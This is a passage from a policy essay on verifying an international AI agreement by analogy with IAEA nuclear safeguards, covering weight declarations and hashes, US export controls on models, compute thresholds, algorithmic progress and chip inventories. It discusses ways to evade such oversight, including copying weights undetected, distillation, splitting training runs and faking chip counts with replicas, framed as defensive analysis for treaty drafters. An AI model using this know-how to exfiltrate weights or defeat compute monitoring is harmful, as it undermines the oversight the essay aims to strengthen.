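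Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a political scientist, criticized the analogy again in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026. According to Minval Politika's Russian translation, they argue that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and that governments built the bomb, while companies are building AI under commercial pressure and faster than states can regulate them. They add that AI has not yet caused an event like Hiroshima, terrible enough to turn fear into political action.

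They also think that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland were put off by the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. This history is a good reason not to expect a declaration to stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence on whether inspectors could discover that the declaration was false, which is the narrower job of verification. Panda is more hopeful about verification. He and McKeon call it one of the places where the otherwise troubled analogy offers useful guidance, although they warn that the main obstacles in the nuclear case were political.

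### Borrowing single tools

A drafter can also go through the IAEA's methods one at a time, without deciding whether AI needs its own IAEA. Krawec does this in her survey of 24 verification tools, which come from the three streams of information the IAEA compares when it evaluates a state: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news and trade data. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in model development and another in computing hardware. She then asks how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could exist.

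The two tools she rates above hardware inventories do not need a conserved quantity. The first is the agency's database of open sources, which is updated twice a day with news, company announcements and scientific papers. Analysts check the entries by hand. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. The second is the voluntary reporting scheme, under which states send the IAEA information beyond their obligations, such as extra trade data, and may send it monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI companies could likewise publish more about incidents and outside audits. Both tools would give analysts more information to compare with a declaration, but neither provides measurements.

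The hardware inventory is the tool that looks most like accountancy. Krawec rates it low because no authority can compel filing, but a treaty could create one. The nuclear list, however, records the type, quantity, form and location of the material itself, and the IAEA uses those figures in its material balance. A hardware list could serve as the closing inventory in a balance of chips, but chips correspond to the centrifuges, not the uranium.

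## Declaring weights, algorithms and know-how

If chips are the equivalent of centrifuges, the closest equivalent of enriched uranium in a data center is the file of weights that a training run produces. A forbidden programme exists to produce that file, so a drafter might reasonably want states to declare it. But anyone who can read the file can copy it. Algorithms and know-how spread even more easily, though a thief can do less with them.

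### A theft that balances

Imagine a store with 500 kg of plutonium and a data center with 12 copies of a model. According to the records, nothing enters or leaves either of them all year. In fact a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from the first and a copy of the model from the second. At the end of the year, the two balances are:

Plutonium: MUF = 500 + 0 − 0 − 492 = 8 kg

Weights: MUF = 12 + 0 − 0 − 12 = 0 copies

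Better measurement makes a loss of plutonium easier to detect, but it would not help detect the theft of weights. Inspectors can already compare two digital files bit by bit without error. They could set the alarm to go off at any difference and never have a false alarm, but they would still have no chance of detecting the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged.

If a developer declares twelve copies of a model's weights but has made a thirteenth, the declaration is missing an entry for the creation of that copy. An operator can calculate how much plutonium a reactor has created, but copying a file leaves at most a line in a server log, which the declarant keeps.

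It is also quick. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10^12 bits, which fits on a portable drive. Over a network running at full speed, the copying times are:

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |

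Nuclear inspectors have more time than AI inspectors would. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage recalls that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a "breakout time" of about a year between deciding to build a bomb and having one. He thinks some important changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities may turn out to take months.

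Brundage favours an international inspectorate that would check that chips aren't going missing and that nobody smuggles weights out on thumb drives. Inspectors could check the chips by counting them, but to check the weights they would have to search everyone who leaves the building and monitor every network connection.

A company can make theft harder by limiting outgoing traffic. At 1 megabit a second, copying 1 TB of weights would take about 93 days. That limit might suit a site that only trains models, but a busy inference service sends out too much data for it. If the service generates a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, at roughly four bytes each, it sends customers 4 TB of text a day, four times the size of the weights. The company can also encrypt the weights and lock the keys inside tamper-resistant devices, which inspectors could count as they do fuel assemblies.

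These measures protect the company from thieves. An inspector also has to consider that the declarant may want to keep an undeclared copy, and whoever trained the model had the file before it was encrypted.

### Fingerprints and lists of holders

A state can still declare something useful about its weights, chiefly a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. The standard function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The string does not reveal the weights, so a company could submit it without giving away its product. The declaration could also list the number of parameters, the FLOP used in training, the organisations that hold copies, and where they store them.

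At a declared site, an inspector would recompute the file's fingerprint. Reading 1 TB at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. If the result matches the declared fingerprint, the file is the one the state declared. If the inspectorate received that fingerprint in January, the file must also have existed by then. The check establishes only whether the file is the declared one, but it does this more exactly than any measurement of plutonium.

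Other entries are harder to confirm. A fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do or how much computation went into it, so the FLOP figure would need separate evidence from the chips.

Fingerprints do less to show that a declaration is complete, because an undeclared file has no fingerprint on record. If inspectors find an unexplained file, they can check whether its fingerprint matches that of a declared model. But if someone has changed one parameter in its last decimal place, the fingerprint won't match, even though the model will behave the same. Rounding every parameter to half a byte would also change the fingerprint, and would cut the file to half a terabyte. Honest companies also change their models often, so the drafters would need a rule for when an altered version becomes a new entry.

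The list of holders serves the same legal purpose as the Protocol's null declarations, because a state that lists three holders when it knows of a fourth has signed a false statement.

### Weights as export goods

The United States has tried twice to control advanced AI models through export law. The first attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule defined "parameters" as any values learned during training. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the operations total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. A treaty drafter could borrow much of this definition.

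The rule required a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 other places, including Japan and the United Kingdom, if they met security conditions. For most of the world, the bureau would presume that licence applications should be refused. One of its stated reasons was that copying would make it "difficult to prevent further dissemination across the world" after a single diversion. The rule therefore focused on preventing the first diversion. It also covered foreign models trained on chips made with US technology, but placed no new restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet.

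Nobody found out whether this would have worked. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new regulation formally removed the weights category on 19 November 2026 and tightened controls on hardware. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it regulates advanced chips and data centers that offer computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

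The second attempt came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

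The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions and restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the withdrawal followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

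The order could take effect quickly because the customers had never held the weights. They sent questions to a service that Anthropic could switch off. Any copy of the weights outside the company's control would have kept running. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it new for the department to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had issued opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

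Anthropic also disputed the reason for it. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but four Members of Congress raised much the same issue with Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking, among other things, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had the capability. If they did, keeping one company's model file in the country would have achieved little. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have a poor record compared with controls on physical goods.

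### Published weights and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a list of holders is pointless, because anyone who downloads the file becomes one. Inspectors can still use the file's fingerprint to recognise unmodified copies, and then they no longer need to ask where those copies came from.

The 2025 rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal them. A treaty would probably need a similar exemption, and how much that weakened the treaty would depend on how far open models trail closed ones. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The lag limits how long a declaration of a closed model's weights can matter, because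 once open models catch up, anyone can download something about as good.

A developer can also copy some of a closed model's ability from its answers. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The teacher's weights stay with its owner, whose records show only customers asking questions.

The quantities can be small. Suppose a developer collects answers totalling 10 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 40 gigabytes of text, a twenty-fifth of the size of the trillion-parameter model. The developer then trains a published model with 100 billion parameters on those answers. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

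6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

One H100-equivalent could do that in about half a year, and a hundred could do it in two days. The 2025 rule would not have applied to the result, because it allowed at least 2 × 10^25 operations of further training on a published model, over 3,000 times what this training used. A student model usually performs worse than its teacher, especially on subjects the answers don't cover, so distillation isn't equivalent to stealing the weights. A company can look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers, but an inventory of weights wouldn't help it find them.

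### Algorithms and know-how

An algorithm can be much smaller than a file of weights. Most large language models rely on an operation called attention, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper and which fits on one line:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text, d is the width of Q and K, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. A programmer can memorise the formula and write it down in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights partly because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. It also noted that closed developers have unpublished methods that produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so some algorithms are valuable secrets.

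If a state describes a secret training algorithm in enough detail for inspectors to check it, the inspectors then have the algorithm, and so does anyone who steals their notes. Declaring plutonium doesn't create this problem, because inspectors can know where it is without having any.

For nuclear research, the Additional Protocol asks only for the location and a general description. An AI declaration could similarly list each large research programme's address, funding body and broad aim. Inspectors could check that the laboratory exists and that the work resembles the description, but they could not tell whether the researchers had left out their best idea.

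Know-how is what engineers learn by doing the work, such as which experiments failed or how to keep thousands of chips working on the same run for months. Much of it is never written down. Engineers who change jobs take it with them, and the old employer usually keeps it too, because their colleagues remember it. A state could declare the names of its leading engineers, but nobody can take an inventory of what they know.

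Export law has tried to deal with this through "deemed exports", which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The 2025 rule waived this for weights when the foreigner worked for a company from the United States or one of the 18 favoured places. But the 2026 order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, until Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Those employees would still know how to build a model even if the order stopped them from using one.

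### Bomb designs and scarce material

Nuclear know-how is just as easy to copy. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor to the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Uranium accounting could not have revealed the theft, because no uranium was missing. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya warhead drawings.

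Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its own bombs, but it still needed years to build an enrichment plant and run it. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had the warhead drawings but no material to put in a warhead. Material accountancy can leave designs to secrecy laws and export controls because each bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Chips play a similar role when a thief takes only algorithms or know-how, because the thief still has to train a model, so the nuclear comparison works fairly well here. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 7,900 H100-equivalents for a year, though better algorithms may lower that figure. Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most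 advanced machines.

A thief who takes the weights can skip the training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the trillion-parameter model, and two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room to work. Running the model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which gives

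4 × 10^14 / (2 × 10^12) = 200 tokens a second.

Sixteen chips would therefore produce up to 3,200 tokens a second. Actual speeds are often lower because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, though models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less arithmetic. Either way, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sixteen chips would draw about 16 kilowatts and would need about 500 years to complete the 10^26 FLOP training run. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without having to train it, and the owner still has the original.

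Whether chip scarcity offers any protection after such a theft depends on the thief's aim. Someone seeking help with a single cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen may need only the two servers. A government that wants 10,000 copies of the model running continuously, each producing 50 tokens a second, needs about 2,500 chips by the same arithmetic, and about 2.5 megawatts to run them. An agreement could plausibly require states to declare a facility of that size, but it would have to cover almost every university computing room to include the two servers.

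## Setting the quantity that matters

An agreement that covers 2,500 chips but exempts two servers needs a threshold somewhere between them. The IAEA has used the same threshold for plutonium since the 1970s, but one for AI is likely to go out of date within a year or two, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

### Eight kilograms and one month

The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. These figures allow for metal lost in manufacturing, and the IAEA glossary warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Each quantity comes with a deadline for noticing that it has gone:

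| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds or unused fuel | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

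The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which allows longer goals for states about which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion.

According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the first set of values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran finds it puzzling that inspectors have a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into components in ten days. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomats to stop the state.

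### Why the nuclear figure hardly moves

In a chain reaction, neutrons from each splitting nucleus must hit other nuclei before they escape. The number of neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases, and how readily it splits, are the same everywhere and do not change over time. Designers can use less plutonium by compressing it harder, but most of that reduction came early. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, report that the Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion. In 1951 the United States tested a device with 1 to 2 kg, which yielded about 1 kiloton. In 1995 Cochran and Paine estimated that a skilled designer would still need about 1 kg for a 1-kiloton explosion.

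Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, concluded that the IAEA's significant quantities were about eight times too high. They wanted 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235. They argued that a significant quantity should be less than the amount needed for one bomb, because a state could collect that amount by taking a little from several plants.

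Press reports and letters reprinted with their paper show that the IAEA partly agreed. Its spokesman, David Kyd, admitted the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. But he said that member states set the benchmarks, and that lowering them could easily double the cost of inspections, then $68 million a year. The head of safeguards replied more guardedly that repeated reviews had found no sufficient reason for a change, and that inspectors had some chance of detecting a loss of any size.

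Other experts disagreed about how far to lower the figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, suggested 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing any reduction because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build a bomb with so little. Cost is still part of the argument. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy already uses 4 kg, and that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same.

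The critics seem to be right about the physics, but the two figures differ by only a factor of eight. Anyone who prefers the lower figure can redo the inspectors' calculations with it, and it will still be right in ten years.

### Compute thresholds

The AI counterpart is the compute threshold, which can limit either the total FLOP used to train a model or the computing capacity of a site, measured in FLOP per second or in chips. Counting chips is enough to check a limit on capacity but not a limit on training FLOP.

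*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which give thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

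| Proposal | Training: monitoring or licence above | Training: ban above | Capacity: monitoring or licence above | Capacity: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100s | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
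| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

All four proposals aim to prevent a catastrophe from the most advanced AI, but the limits above which they ban training differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

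The limits on training and capacity also have to be set together, because capacity determines how quickly an owner could exceed a training limit. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% use. Under the strictest proposal, an uninspected owner of that many chips could pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days and the ban on post-training in six months, but would need five years to break the main ban. Under Aguirre's scheme, a data center just below the capacity ban could complete a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. Under Miotti and colleagues' scheme, the largest permitted data center would need eight years.

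Legislators have chosen numbers in the same range. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links above 100 gigabits a second. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European and federal American rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

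The EU can update its threshold, though the Act gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to single out the most advanced models, because more models pass 10^25 every year as training runs grow. A treaty that forbids a particular dangerous capability has to lower its threshold over time, because that capability takes less and less compute to reach.

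### How fast the need falls

Algorithmic progress means that developers reach the same performance with less computation. The most common estimate of its rate is about threefold a year. This estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the required computation halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts that to 2.83-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and another measures the cost of using models, which may not fall at the same rate as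 the cost of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

Some estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, published one of about sixtyfold a year, or a halving every two months. For each of several capability levels, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate by fitting a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before. It then averages these rates using subjective weights.

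The high figure describes catch-up, not progress by the leaders. Later developers may have an easier job than the first one, for instance because they can train on the leader's answers. The figure still matters for a treaty, which has to deal with followers too.

These estimates are fragile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless comparison could suggest an improvement of about 240 million-fold a year (5^12), by assuming that a fivefold gain repeats every month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks the computation needed falls several-fold a year, and perhaps tenfold or more. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the gain may also come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a poor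 name for it.

### A threshold that falls for three years

Suppose that 10^26 FLOP is just enough to train a model that an agreement wants to prevent. The run needs

10^26 / (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 7,900 H100-equivalents for a year.

If algorithms and data improve at a steady rate, the number of chips needed for a year-long run falls as follows:

| Fall in the FLOP needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
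|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 7,900 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 990 |
| Threefold a year | 7,900 | 2,600 | 880 | 290 |
| Sixfold a year | 7,900 | 1,300 | 220 | 37 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 7,900 | 130 | 2.2 | 0.04 |

At threefold a year, the facility's power draw shrinks from about 8 megawatts to 290 kilowatts, far below the size that satellites can reliably find. At sixfold, the chips fit in five standard servers. At the last entry in the table, one chip could finish the job in about two weeks. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold, says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough. If the need for plutonium fell threefold a year, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years.

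The time available for detection shrinks as well. Today, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete the run in 29 days, which is close to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. After three years of threefold annual improvement, it would need about 26 hours. Monthly inspections would then come too late, even if the inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

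These figures assume that the rate stays constant, that 40% utilization is right, and that the dangerous level of capability corresponds to 10^26 FLOP today, which nobody knows. They also assume that chips don't improve; newer ones would reduce the number of devices further. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a small, secret project gets the same efficiency gains as a large company. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that many measured gains depend on the scale of training, so they may be smaller on a few dozen chips. If so, the figures in the last column fall too fast.

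### What training FLOP leaves out

Even a well-chosen limit on training FLOP covers less than it once did. Developers used to put most of the computation into pre-training, where a model learns to predict text. Now they often follow this with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts is inference, so during much of this stage the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve customers.

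A developer can also start from weights that someone else has published. If the agreement counts only the developer's own computation, the original training doesn't count toward the limit. This is a good reason for the separate ban that Scher and colleagues propose on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. That threshold is still generous. At 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, a model with 100 billion parameters could generate and train on 125 billion tokens before reaching it. Eight H100-equivalents could do that in a year.

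Measuring only the final training run also leaves out the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI reported in a March 2026 newsletter that final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development. A limit on each run would not restrict many of those experiments, including the ones that make the next run cheaper.

After training, developers can get better results by letting the model compute for longer before it answers. For a model with a trillion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If the model works through a million tokens first, it uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a thousand times as much, while its training FLOP stays the same. Limits on capacity deal with this better, because a state that wants millions of long answers needs many chips, whatever its training records show.

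A developer can get around a capacity limit by dividing a run among several sites. Eight data centers with just under 1,000 H100s each could together perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and none would need a licence under Aguirre's capacity threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s, the developer would need about 500 sites. Splitting a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less bandwidth to make it easier. Such methods would also have weakened the American reporting rule, which applied only to clusters with fast networks. A limit on total FLOP covers a divided run, provided that someone adds up the FLOP performed at each site.

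### Keeping a threshold useful

Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. That solves the legal problem, but a threshold can become far too high between reviews. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, a threshold reviewed every two years would be nine times too high by the end of each period. If it fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be 36 times too high.

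A drafter can allow for this by setting the initial threshold low. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP today, a ban at 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin, which would last about four years at threefold a year, two and a half at sixfold and just over one at sixtyfold. But the ban would also stop new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and whose weights anyone can already download.

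Each reduction also brings more and smaller facilities under the agreement. In the nuclear case, IAEA member states kept the 8 kg figure even after the agency's own spokesman had called it too high, partly because a lower one would cost more. That figure needed only one correction, whereas an AI threshold would need one almost every year. It would therefore be safer for the threshold to fall automatically unless the parties vote to stop it. They would still have to agree on a rate, and estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold.

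The most capable systems will probably still need the most compute, so a count of chips should remain a fair guide to which country is ahead. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and better algorithms help the owners of large clusters as well as small ones. But a chip count doesn't help with a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, such as useful advice on making a pathogen, because a model that gives such advice is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Chip counts are also a less reliable guide if the leaders stop advancing. If a treaty stops them, a secret project only has to reach a fixed level of capability to catch up.

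Scher and colleagues go furthest and would restrict research that lowers the need for compute, using interviews and whistleblower protections to check compliance. This addresses the cause, but inspectors would have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips. It may also miss part of the problem if Epoch AI is right that much of the progress comes from better data. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work the question of how far research bans could slow the fall in compute needs. The best hope for slowing it may be the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many gains depend on scale. If that holds, a ban on large training runs would itself slow the fall, without inspectors having to judge anyone's research.

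## Counting chips and closing the balance

A limit on computing capacity, whether it is 16 H100s or 10,000, is useful only if inspectors know how many chips each owner has. They could count chips much as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. The owner would list every chip by serial number and record each arrival and departure, and inspectors would visit from time to time to compare the list with the chips in the racks.

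### The chip balance

A drafter can write the balance for one site on a single line:

missing chips = opening stock + purchases − sales − losses − stock on site

"Purchases" means every chip that arrives, including transfers from the owner's other sites. "Sales" means every working chip that leaves. "Losses" means chips the owner has scrapped.

Suppose a site opens the year with 20,000 H100s, receives 6,000, sells 1,000 and scraps 500. It should then have 24,500, but inspectors find only 23,000:

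20,000 + 6,000 − 1,000 − 500 − 23,000 = 1,500

In a year, the missing chips could perform

1,500 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Whoever has these chips would need 19 days to pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a little over six months to pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than five years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips would fit in 188 servers and draw about 1.5 megawatts, too little for satellites to find them reliably.

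Measurement error can't explain this shortfall, as it might at a plutonium plant. Inspectors can also use the serial numbers to find out which 1,500 chips are missing, when they arrived and who last signed for them.

The agreement first has to define what counts as one item. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single server with 72 B200 processors, which Nvidia sells in pairs as 36 "superchips". An owner could enter the same server as 1, 36 or 72 items. Epoch AI, which estimates the world's stock of AI chips, finds that industry sources often mix these units up. The list also has to include each chip's model, because 24,500 newer chips may be worth several times as much as 24,500 H100s.

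### Ways to falsify the count

A serial number is often on a sticker that can be removed and reattached. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused employees and associates of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas so that compliance staff would think the real servers were still there. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, two brokers allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors claim that surveillance cameras filmed this and that the replicas also fooled the department's auditors.

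If the allegations are true, the auditors could have checked every number against the list and found no discrepancy. A better check uses a secret digital key that the manufacturer puts in each chip. Inspectors send the chip a random number to sign and verify the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica cannot produce a valid signature. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but inspectors would need the owner to switch the chip on and let them connect to it.

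Inspectors wouldn't have to test every chip. Suppose the owner of the 24,500-chip site replaces the missing 1,500 with replicas. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who test 38 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one replica. If only 16 chips are replicas, though, they must test about 3,300 for the same chance.

An owner can also replace a newer chip with an older one or alter a chip's software so that it reports the wrong model. Inspectors could detect a slow chip by timing a standard calculation. An owner could defeat both tests by borrowing genuine chips from another site just before a visit, unless inspectors visit the two sites on the same day or the chips' keys are already on record at the other site.

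The entry for losses needs particular care because owners could report working chips as failed. If 5% of chips fail each year, an honest owner of a site this size scraps more than 1,200 annually, so a dishonest one could write off 1,500 working chips without attracting much attention. Overstating the plutonium in waste works the same way, but false chip losses are simpler to prevent. The agreement can require owners to keep dead chips until inspectors have identified them and watched someone destroy them.

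When chips are resold, the seller's record should close only when the buyer reports receiving the same serial numbers. If the buyer is in a country outside the agreement, there may be no such report, and the drafters must decide whether to allow the sale at all.

The hardest error to find is in the opening stock. If the owner leaves 1,500 chips off the first list and keeps them elsewhere, the balance will still close every year, because those chips never enter it. Inspectors can find them only through records that the owner doesn't control.

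### Using manufacturers' records

The best outside records would come from chipmakers, because there are so few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking new chips on this concentration. Epoch AI finds that ownership is also fairly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

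| Step | Who does it | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML | Machines delivered |
| Advanced wafers, the silicon discs that hold the circuits | TSMC, almost entirely | Wafers processed and working dies cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks shipped |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the die to its memory | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
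| Servers | Many assemblers, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus | Chips in each server, and its buyer |
| Data centers | Five large owners and many small ones | Chips installed |

Packaging is the best place to start the count, because chips aren't finished before then and afterwards spread out to assemblers, resellers and thousands of buildings. Inspectors at the packaging plants could record each chip's key and compare their list with every later declaration. Any chip that no owner had declared or scrapped would count as missing, even if every site's own balance closed.

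Inspectors could also check the packaging plants' figures against their suppliers'. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and a plant receives 8 million stacks, it can make at most a million chips. If it reports 950,000, it should be able to show inspectors the other 400,000 stacks in storage or scrap. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from outside. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the components its chip estimates imply with analysts' estimates of supply.

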